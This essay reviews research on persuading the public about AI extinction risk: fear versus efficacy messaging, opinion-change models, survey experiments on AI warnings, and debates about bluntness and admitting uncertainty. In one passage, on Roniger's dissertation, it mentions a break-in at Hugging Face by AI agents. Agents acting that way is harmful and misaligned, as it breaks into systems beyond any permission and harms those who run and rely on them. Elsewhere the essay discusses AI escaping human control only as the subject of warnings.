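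Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't. Part of that gap could come from other differences between the studies, since researchers who write careful efficacy statements may also write better messages. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) avoided this problem by using only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations, but only when efficacy was high, and raising efficacy changed it by 0.71, but only when the threat was high. Only six experiments met the conditions for inclusion, so the exact figures are uncertain.

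These results seem to conflict, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work somewhat even without an efficacy statement. But people may already know of an effective response that the message leaves out. Smokers, for example, know that quitting would help even if a leaflet doesn't mention it. Few people have an equally obvious remedy in mind for an AI that escapes human control, so an AI warning that offers none is probably like the messages in Peters and colleagues' low-efficacy experiments, where the threat alone had no effect.

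Tannenbaum also found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, which is more encouraging for people collecting signatures than for people building a lasting movement. Messages changed behaviour when they stressed both the severity of a harm and the audience's own risk. Those that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Extinction warnings may share this weakness because they seem remote from most listeners' lives.

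Most of this research concerns health, though, and only 71 of the 248 samples included any measure of how frightened people were. Some fields also have little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes, information-seeking and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

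### Doom and gloom about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is, because no individual can remove the danger alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used what they call "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

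Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one real tree for each page they completed.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten interventions, but it did not have the largest effect on any other outcome. An exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points.

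People who saw the gloomy message also planted fewer trees than the control group, perhaps because they felt paralyzed. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a few trees may seem pointless to people who have just read about an enormous problem. But the letter to a child and an appeal to work together also reduced planting, and neither is especially frightening. The exercises that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Impatience may not fully explain the results, though, because some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

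The results on policy support are more worrying for anyone who wants to frighten an undecided audience. The gloomy message appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65 out of 100. The average participant's belief was about 86, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would have missed this. An exercise about effective collective action, which is close to what Witte means by efficacy, raised policy support among people with initial beliefs between about 35 and 90.

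A person who is unsure whether AI is dangerous may react more like the doubtful group than like the average participant. The comparison with climate sceptics is loose, because many of them have heard the argument for decades and rejected it, while many people have never thought about AI risk. Vlasceanu and colleagues also did not measure belief before people saw the messages, so they estimated it with a statistical model. Even so, fear seems to have made people who were already convinced talk more about the problem while putting some doubters off the solutions, which a campaigner would miss by looking only at how often people shared the message.

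### Fear and hope about AI at Oxford

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger directly tested the effect of emotional tone in AI warnings. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth served as a control. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they escaped human control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

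The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of the fear article's readers chose "extremely high", against 2% of the control group. The share choosing "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were the same size, the 9% and 2% represent about 27 and six people, and the margin of error on the difference is between three and four percentage points. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but about nine in ten people who had just read the fear article still chose a lower answer.

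Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three article groups than in the control group, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Because the hope group had the highest average, an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Roniger posted her results, said the hope article created greater support for regulation, but the data don't establish that. The hope article raised perceived risk less than the fear article did, but its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This may explain why support for regulation was about as high in the hope group as in the fear group.

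The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope. Readers who learn that researchers are making good progress may see less need to stop. So the best tone depends partly on the policy. Advocates of inspections seem to lose little by sounding hopeful, but advocates of a pause may undermine their own demand by doing so.

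In Roniger's study, people who read the fear article said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to start a conversation about it in the next six months. The hope article had a similar effect, and both effects were small. These were intentions rather than actions, but there was no sign of the avoidance that Witte's model predicts when frightened people feel helpless.

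Readers found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect on perceived risk. Repeating such messages for years could damage a campaign's credibility more than a single experiment can show.

Roniger rightly advises caution about her results. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so some of her findings may be flukes, and the dissertation was unpublished when she posted them. She also used only one article per tone. In a reply to a reader, she said she wrote all three articles herself to keep them comparable, but accepted that they differed in more than emotion. For instance, the hope article had to include information about safety work that the fear article left out.

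To separate the effect of emotion from that of the rest of the text, she asked people how they had felt while reading. This helps only partly, because she could not randomly assign feelings as she did the articles. Someone already worried about AI may feel more fear while reading and also want a pause, even if the fear did not change their mind.

The experiment also predates the events of 2025 and 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. A frightening article might now seem more believable, or might add less to fears that people already have. No experiment seems to have repeated her comparison of fear and hope since the break-in.

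### Stories about one person

Stories can also arouse emotion. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story about harm from AI.

Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories about an identifiable victim than after stories that gave statistics. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, which accounted for the difference. Psychologists have found the same pattern in charity appeals, where people often feel more for one person in need than for many.

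A writer warning of extinction could follow one family through the catastrophe, but a more detailed story may sound more like a film. The experiment measured only concern, so it does not show whether vivid stories lead people to act or to avoid the subject.

### Hope is not the same as efficacy

Roniger's mixed article, which began with fear and ended with hope, raised perceived risk less than the fear article and did not clearly increase support for regulation more than the others did. One possible reason is that it followed fear with hope rather than with the efficacy message Witte would recommend. Readers who learn that talented people are working on the problem may feel hopeful but conclude that they needn't do anything. With an efficacy message, they learn that a particular response would work and that they can help bring it about.

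The bus driver could hear a hopeful interview that gives him nothing to do, or a grim one that ends with his senator's phone number. Under Witte's model, the grim one should work better, provided he believes that calling would make a difference. Roniger's results partly fit this, because readers who believed regulation would work also tended to support it. But she asked them whether a government agency would be effective, not whether they themselves could influence its creation.

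Perceived risk alone may not produce support for regulation. Roniger noted that Republicans in her sample saw more risk from AI than other participants but were less willing to regulate it. Frightening them further might do little to increase their support if their objection is to government agencies.

An experiment that separated tone from efficacy would need four versions of the same warning. Two would be frightening and two calm, and one of each pair would end with a specific action and a reason to think it would work. The researchers would also have to measure beforehand how worried people were about AI, to check whether fear puts doubters off, as it seemed to with climate policy. They would need to count phone calls to Congress as well as survey answers, because in the climate experiment the message that increased sharing the most also went with fewer trees planted.

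## How far a claim can stand from what the listener believes

In the climate experiment, the gloomy message seemed to make doubters resist it, while it made convinced people talk more. The doubters may have resisted because the message was further from what they believed. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might likewise listen to a speaker who says 35% and dismiss one who says 95%. If so, 35% would persuade better, whatever the speaker's tone. But if people move the same share of the way towards any number they hear, the speaker who says 95% would move them most.

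### Claims a listener will consider

In 1961, the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out a theory of such limits, called social judgement theory. In this theory, a person has their own view on a question, a range of other views they are willing to consider (the latitude of acceptance) and a range they reject (the latitude of rejection). A claim they are willing to consider moves their view towards it, while a claim they reject has little or no effect and seems further from their view than it is. A listener who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might hear "a 60% chance" and later remember the speaker as certain of catastrophe. The theory also holds that people who care strongly about their view reject more of the alternatives, so a claim far from the listener's view should be more likely to persuade undecided people than committed ones.

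Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether a message can be too far from the listener's view to persuade them (Nemecek, 1985, *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*). In 1957, Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that people changed their opinions most when a message was moderately far from their own view, and very little when it was close or very distant. In 1960, Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and found that the greater the disagreement, the more the students changed their opinions.

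Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith argued in 1963 that a claim far from a person's own view makes them uncomfortable, and that they can relieve the discomfort by changing their mind or by dismissing the speaker as ill-informed. The more credible the speaker, the harder it is to dismiss him. In their experiments, a moderately credible source was most persuasive when its claim was moderately far from people's own views, while a highly credible source was not significantly less persuasive when its claim was much further away.

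Bochner and Insko suspected that these claims had not been extreme enough to show where a credible speaker stops persuading people. In 1966 they gave people recommendations ranging from eight hours of sleep a night down to none, and attributed them to a source of high or moderate credibility. They expected opinion change to rise and then fall for both sources as the recommendations became more extreme. For the highly credible source, it mostly kept rising, and a straight line fitted the data better than a curve. Opinion change dropped sharply at the recommendation of no sleep, but the drop was not statistically significant. Listeners may reject an extreme claim about AI less readily than the participants rejected that recommendation, because people know from experience that they cannot live without sleep but have no experience of human extinction.

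A recommendation of no sleep is also far from what people expect an expert to say, so surprise rather than distance may explain the drop. Suppose a listener who puts the risk at 10% expects a campaigner to say 90% and an industry executive to say 5%, and both say 50%. Both claims are 40 points from the listener's own view, but the campaigner's is 40 points lower than expected and the executive's is 45 points higher. Nemecek varied distance and surprise separately in an experiment with 183 college students. He had predicted that surprise would account for the whole effect of distance, but distance still had an effect when he held surprise constant.

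### A rule for how far people move

Guillaume Deffuant, who builds computer models of opinion, and his colleagues use a simple rule with a sharp limit, called bounded confidence. Let *x* be the listener's estimate, *c* the claim, *d* the listener's tolerance and *m* a fraction between 0 and 1:

- If *c* is within *d* of *x*, the new estimate is *x* + *m*(*c* − *x*).
- Otherwise, the estimate stays at *x*.

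Suppose a listener puts the risk at 10%, has a tolerance of 30 points, and moves 0.3 of the way toward any claim within that tolerance. A claim of 35% is 25 points away, so the listener moves 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, to 17.5%. A claim of 95% is 85 points away and has no effect. The claim that moves this listener most is 40%, at the edge of the tolerance, which adds 9 points.

A listener who trusts the speaker may have a wider tolerance. With a tolerance of 90 points, the claim of 95% moves the listener from 10% to 35.5%. At this tolerance, a higher claim always moves the listener further, up to 100%, so the most persuasive claim depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker.

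A rejected claim might also push the listener's estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose that a claim outside the tolerance moves the estimate away from it by a tenth of the distance. With a tolerance of 30 points, the claim of 95% then lowers the estimate from 10% to 1.5%, whereas under the basic rule the estimate would stay at 10%.

Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, tested whether people behave in any of these ways. They had 448 people read about an armed bank robbery, with a guideline recommending ten years in prison. Participants then read that a judge had imposed 15, 30 or 50 years, and said what sentence they thought right. Huang and colleagues compared four mathematical models with the answers. The model with the most support has no sharp limit and no repulsion. In it, a listener takes a weighted average of their own view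 and the claim, and gives the claim less weight the further away it seems:

new estimate = (*w*₀*x* + *w*Δ*c*) / (*w*₀ + *w*Δ), where Δ = e^(−*γkD*/*P*)

Here *w*₀ is the strength of the listener's own view, *w* is the importance of the message and *D* is the distance between them. *P* is the width of the range of positions the listener has in mind, and *γ* and *k* are constants. Suppose *w*₀ and *w* are equal, *P* is 30 points and *γk* is 1. For a claim of 35%, *D* is 25 points and Δ is e^(−25/30), or 0.43, so the claim counts for 43% as much as the listener's own view and raises the estimate by 7.6 points.

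The table shows how many points the listener at 10% moves under each rule. The settings are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Claim | Tolerance of 30 | Tolerance of 90 | Tolerance of 30, with repulsion | Gradual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3 | +3 | +3 | +4.2 |
| 35% | +7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 | +7.6 |
| 50% | 0 | +12 | −4 | +8.3 |
| 70% | 0 | +18 | −6 | +7.2 |
| 95% | 0 | +25.5 | −8.5 | +4.7 |

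If listeners discount claims gradually, a speaker who makes an extreme claim persuades them less but does not push them the other way. It is less clear whether distant claims repel people in practice. Zhao and Fink, in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, note that researchers have paid little attention to how this "boomerang" effect would work. Most people also do not feel strongly about a stranger's prison sentence, and listeners with more at stake might react more sharply.

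The rules also imply different orders for an advocate's claims. Under bounded confidence, the advocate should start low and build up, because accepting one claim makes the listener willing to accept a slightly higher one. The listener at 10% would accept a claim of 95% only after reaching 65%. Each accepted claim moves the listener at most 9 points, so reaching 65% would take at least seven well-chosen claims.

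Under the discounting model, a moderate claim is more persuasive after an extreme one. If the listener has just heard someone say 95%, the range of positions they have in mind might widen from 30 points to 95. A claim of 35% then seems closer, and it raises their estimate by 10.9 points instead of 7.6. Huang and colleagues report that a 1983 experiment by Fink and others supported this prediction, because people changed their beliefs more when they heard an extreme message before a moderate one than in the opposite order. So an extreme claim may help a cause even among people who reject the claim, if somebody makes a more moderate one afterwards.

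### When listeners also persuade one another

People discuss what they hear, so a speaker's effect on one listener can spread to others or fade. *How can extremism prevail?* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002) simulates a population whose members meet in random pairs. Each person has an opinion and a degree of uncertainty about it, and both can change when they talk to someone. An extremist in this model is a person at one end of the opinion scale who is very sure of their opinion.

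The model treats each person's opinion and uncertainty as a range. One person influences another only if the overlap between their ranges covers more than half of the influencer's range. Suppose an undecided woman puts the risk at 50%, give or take 50 points, so her range covers the whole scale. A campaigner puts it at 95%, give or take 5 points. His range of 90 to 100% lies entirely inside hers, so he has full influence on her. But the overlap is only a tenth of her range, so she has no influence on him.

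If people move three tenths of the way, as before, the listener's estimate rises to 63.5%. Her uncertainty also shrinks towards the campaigner's, from 50 points to 36.5, giving her a range of 27 to 100%. She then meets a colleague who puts the risk at 10%, give or take 10. His range ends at 20%, below the bottom of hers, so he cannot influence her. Had she met the colleague first, her estimate would have fallen to 38%, with a range of 0 to 76%, and the campaigner would have had no influence. A confident sceptic therefore has the same advantage as a confident alarmist, and whoever reaches an unsure listener first can keep the other from influencing her.

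In their simulations, Deffuant and colleagues found that extremists either influenced only the people near them or attracted the whole population, depending on the settings. According to Meadows and Cliff, the older bounded-confidence model could end with most people near the centre, typically when uncertainty was low, or with the population split between both extremes, when uncertainty was high. It could not produce a moderate population that drifts to a single extreme, as has happened in real societies, but the 2002 model can. In *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, Amblard and Deffuant recall seeing the whole population go to one end even when both ends started with equal numbers of extremists. The direction then presumably depends on chance, such as who meets whom early on.

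If opinion about AI works like this, a very unsure public could come to agree with either side, even the one with the weaker argument. But the simulations show only what would happen if people followed the rule. They use no data on AI, and real people can often tell when someone is confident without good reason.

### Two articles in *Time*

If people ignore claims far from their own view, an article saying that everyone will die should move them less than a milder one. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, compared several news items about AI. It recruited 350 Americans online in seven groups of 50, and each group read or watched one item. Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century.

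Two of the seven items were articles from *Time*. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the only way to deal with the threat was to shut down AI development. In the other, Barten and Yampolskiy wrote that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever. The average estimate rose by 11 points among Yudkowsky's readers, the largest rise for any item, and by about 4 points among readers of the other article, one of the two smallest. Concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.3 points in both groups.

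These results suggest that readers can be moved by claims far from what they already believe. The median rose as well as the average, which suggests that the 11-point average rise didn't come from only a few converts, and the four smallest median rises were all for other items. But with groups of 50, the seven-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. If individual changes typically varied by about 20 points, chance could easily produce a gap of up to eight. The articles also differed in more than how extreme they were, so the result doesn't show that Yudkowsky's certainty or his demand made the difference.

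The Observatory also found that items from more trusted outlets raised awareness more often. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, and about half of those who saw items from these outlets became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Trust in Fox News was 55% and 62% in its two groups, and only around 30% became more aware. This is consistent with people tolerating more distant claims from sources they trust. But one of the Fox items was a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI, so the message differed as well as the source. The Observatory also measured awareness by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction, and someone who has just read about AI and extinction may list AI because it is fresh in their mind.

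An earlier study with the same design covered both Americans and the Dutch. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes the study, in which Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory showed 500 people one article or video each. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A reader commenting on the summary warned that people on Prolific, the site used to recruit participants, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

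Neither study had a control group that saw unrelated material, so the Observatory could not tell how much of the rise came from the warnings.

### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll that included an irrelevant argument. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, asking how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each participant then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and answered the first question again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh was also presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

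In the main round, with 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points after the ten real arguments. Of the participants, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The music argument raised estimates less than most of the others, but participants rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they thought it made a good case about music. A warning's "compelling" score is a poor guide to whether it will change anyone's estimate.

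The answers were also noisy. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. Readers of a before-and-after study that reports only the average would not see any of this.

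The argument that experts are worried did worst, although advocates often use it. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. Their own estimates before reading anything averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A commenter on the AI Impacts post pointed out that people who started above 5% would naturally lower their estimates. The bounded-confidence rule also predicts a drop. With a tolerance of 30 points and a fraction of 0.3, someone at 24% who hears 5% falls by 5.7 points.

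A modest number can reassure people who were already more worried than the speaker, which makes it hard to pick one number for a mixed audience. Suppose half the listeners put the risk at 10% and half at 50%, and that they all move 30% of the way toward any claim within 30 points of their own estimate and ignore claims further away. A claim of 35% raises the lower half's estimate by 7.5 points but reduces the upper half's by 4.5, for an average rise of 1.5. A claim of 75% doesn't change the lower half's estimate and raises the upper half's by 7.5, for an average rise of 3.75. The 75% claim produces the larger average rise, but it only persuades people who were already worried, so an advocate who wants to persuade the unworried half should still say 35%.

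### Counterarguments with and without a reply

In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows. One argument is that people will build very competent AI systems that pursue their own goals and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, so AI will end up controlling the future. The first counterargument under it is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

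With counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change. The sample is small, but if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates went up overall. It did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

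This is discouraging for advocates who want to present both sides, though the counterarguments came last, without responses. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, and another thought a back-and-forth would work very differently from a list.

The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a back-and-forth of this kind. The moderator, Greg Kestin, presented Nate Soares with counterarguments collected from colleagues. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. Even so, Kestin and Soares found that of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 gave higher estimates afterwards, six gave lower estimates and 54 did not change.

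The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, to 70%, but the answer bands in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide, so it could not have risen by less.

Soares's replies may explain the difference from the AI Impacts result, but so could the audience. Before the event, 93% of the Harvard respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results from the remaining 89 respondents would overstate how persuasive it was.

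The event also had no control group, but the organisers could have created a rough one by randomly assigning half the audience to answer the survey only before the talk and the other half only afterwards. The difference between the two halves' answers would have estimated the effect of the whole evening, though not of Soares's arguments alone.

The event provides little evidence about how people react to claims far from their own view. Near-certainty was about 45 percentage points above the typical starting estimate in that room, but it would be about 85 points above the estimate of someone who starts at 10%. Starting estimates did not significantly predict whose estimates moved, whereas bounded confidence with a narrow tolerance would predict movement mainly among people already close to Soares's view. A sample of 89 people is too small to rule that pattern out, though.

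Prior familiarity mattered more. People who knew the subject well had begun with estimates similar to the newcomers', so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger rise. Those with moderate prior exposure raised their estimates by 10 points on average, nearly as much as newcomers. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are very weak evidence for that.

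One explanation comes from the weights in Huang and colleagues' formula. Ignoring the discount for distance, a newcomer who gives their own view the same weight as the talk moves halfway towards the speaker, while an expert who gives their own view four times the weight of the talk moves only a fifth of the way. A simpler explanation is that experts had already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account.

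Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares did not survey them a third time, so it is unclear whether this confidence lasted. If it did, a sceptic who spoke to them a month later would find them harder to persuade; otherwise, they might change their minds again just as easily.

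## Certainty, exaggeration and credibility

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares told the audience what he believes about AI without softening it. He thinks others who fear AI should do the same, and that many of them hedge out of cowardice. Critics reply that people who issue such strong warnings will lose credibility if nothing happens. The two sides partly misunderstand each other because people often confuse confidence, bluntness and exaggeration.

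Confidence is how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true, and bluntness is how plainly the speaker states it. Exaggeration is overstating a claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% can be blunt without being confident, by saying "I think there's a one in four chance that this kills everyone, including you." Someone who puts it at 95% and tells a senator that AI raises "some issues worth monitoring" is confident but not blunt. If the person who puts it at 25% says "AI will kill everyone", they are exaggerating, even if they say it politely.

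### The case for bluntness

Soares set out his argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post on the web forum LessWrong, and in his replies to commenters. He starts by observing that people who fear companies are racing to build machines that could wipe out humanity often talk to politicians about terrorists with biological weapons instead, because they expect that to be better received.

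He gives several reasons why this is a mistake. The substitute is often no more welcome than the real concern. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years. Discussing the substitute also takes time away from the main danger and can confuse people who are trying to work out what the problem is. It can turn people who would have agreed about extinction into opponents because they dislike the milder proposals. Listeners may also sense that the speaker is holding something back.

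If all this is true, Soares suspects, speakers have missed it because they mistake their discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that the audience would react badly. When they do give such a warning, they often sound ashamed and listeners notice, so the reaction is a poor test of the message.

He judges courage by whether speakers have plainly named the main problem as they see it, not by their tone or how much alarm they cause. A speaker can politely tell a senator what they believe, add that the senator need not agree, and offer to cooperate on other matters. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people, and his argument does not justify exaggeration.

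### What happened to SB 1047

Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risk. He is friends with some of the people who helped draft the bill and describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to write explicitly about the threat of extinction and to propose rules strong enough to avert it. The first drafts were mild, the legislature weakened them, and the governor still vetoed the bill. One of the drafters concluded that it was slightly too controversial and a weaker bill might have become law.

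Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying that it would protect established technology companies from newcomers. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He added that the bill's modesty looked suspicious, because people who believed everyone was about to die would ask for more than an annual report.

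Soares concedes that he and the drafter each read the evidence as support for what they already thought. A commenter asked whose mind a stronger bill would have changed, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against the weak one. Soares answered that he remembers expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admits that hindsight may have affected this memory. So the two friends were partly using different standards, since the drafter cared about whether the bill became law and Soares cared about what people would learn from it.

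Other commenters questioned the advice itself. One agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed, but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid and may not feel free to disagree. Soares accepted this. He had also suggested that people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% should tell officials what they agree on, that the race is reckless and should stop. A commenter replied that nobody who puts the risk at 25% can honestly say that without specifying what kind of stop they want, because a badly designed one could make things much worse. The commenter compared them to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and got a different government from the one they wanted. This is a strong objection, since a speaker can be honest about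 the danger and still overstate the case for a remedy.

The post's evidence comes from experience with readers and officials, not from an experiment. Soares asked about seven national security professionals for comments on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This was better than he had expected, but most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and nobody knows how the same seven would have responded to a more cautious book. Officials who accept a dinner invitation from people worried about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it publicly, which suggests that they still saw a political risk in agreeing with it. The post also asked readers to preorder the book, so Soares had a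 reason to sound encouraging.

One commenter offered some independent support. After about a year at PauseAI, this person had given up on recruiting people through more immediate concerns. When the organisers of a Facebook group for 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. This seems to conflict with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children did much better than extinction. Perhaps a theme that people find compelling in a survey does little to draw them to a group whose main purpose is something else.

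### Which admissions of uncertainty cost trust

Many experts hedge less than they could because they expect people to trust them less if they admit what they don't know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate with a statement, in place of the range, that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Results were similar when the experiment used figures on tigers in India and on global warming.

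The table shows effects compared with giving a number on its own. They are in standard deviations, pooled across all four experiments. Only two of the experiments tested single words such as "estimated".

| What the text added | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range around the estimate | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that it could be higher or lower | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |
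| "Estimated" or "around" | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

So giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the figure and barely reduced their trust in its source, while vaguely admitting uncertainty reduced trust in both more. Words like "estimated" were harmless mainly because readers did not notice that they expressed uncertainty.

The format of the range sometimes affected trust. In one experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. This wide range barely changed their trust in the figure. Trust did fall when the text left out the central estimate or wrote the range as "±99,000". In an experiment on immigration, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In the team's test on the BBC News website, with about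 1,500 readers, adding a range to the unemployment rate made the rate seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

All these figures were about the past or present, whereas warnings about AI are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both kinds. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12. They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week.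 Adding a wide range to the forecast, from 371 to 1,081 deaths, did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it.

These averages may conceal disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that in some older studies 25 to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as the opposite. Kerr and colleagues mention a study in which giving a range for future Covid deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. In their own experiments, they never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so advocates shouldn't expect it to.

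If a speaker on AI says "nobody really knows how dangerous this is", that is close to the vague statement in the experiments. "My estimate is 20%, and the researchers I talk to mostly say between 5 and 50%" is close to a range around an estimate, and should reduce trust less. The comparison is imperfect, because civil servants calculate unemployment from data and nobody can calculate the chance of extinction that way, so a listener may reasonably ask where the 20% came from. The experiments also measured trust rather than worry or policy support, and a listener could trust the speaker completely but still decide that a 20% risk doesn't warrant protest.

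### Confident advisers who turn out wrong

The people in these experiments never learned whether the figures were right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) let some of their participants find out. The researchers asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess ten strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure, others about 30%. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. Half the advisers were right all five times, and the other half were wrong each time by roughly 20 to 40 pounds.

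Accurate advisers gained from sounding confident, but advisers who were confident and wrong got low credibility ratings. In a second study, participants either had no information about advisers' accuracy or had to pay for it, and confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident.

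This evidence suggests that a speaker who sounds certain of human extinction should have an advantage with listeners who know little about AI, because nobody can check the prediction until it is too late. In some mathematical models of opinion, overstated claims can even win a public debate. But the same speaker usually makes other claims that people can check, such as predictions about what AI systems will do within two years. A confident mistake about one of those could make people doubt the warning about extinction too.

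### The crying-wolf argument

The crying-wolf argument is that a warning that doesn't come true makes people less likely to believe later warnings, including correct ones. Some people who fear AI made this argument in 2023. They reasoned that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would by 2028 remember many alarmed experts and no disaster, and would stop listening just as the danger became acute. Others replied that by then AI would be doing such impressive things that nobody would find the old worries silly. The reply has held up better so far, given how much AI has advanced since.

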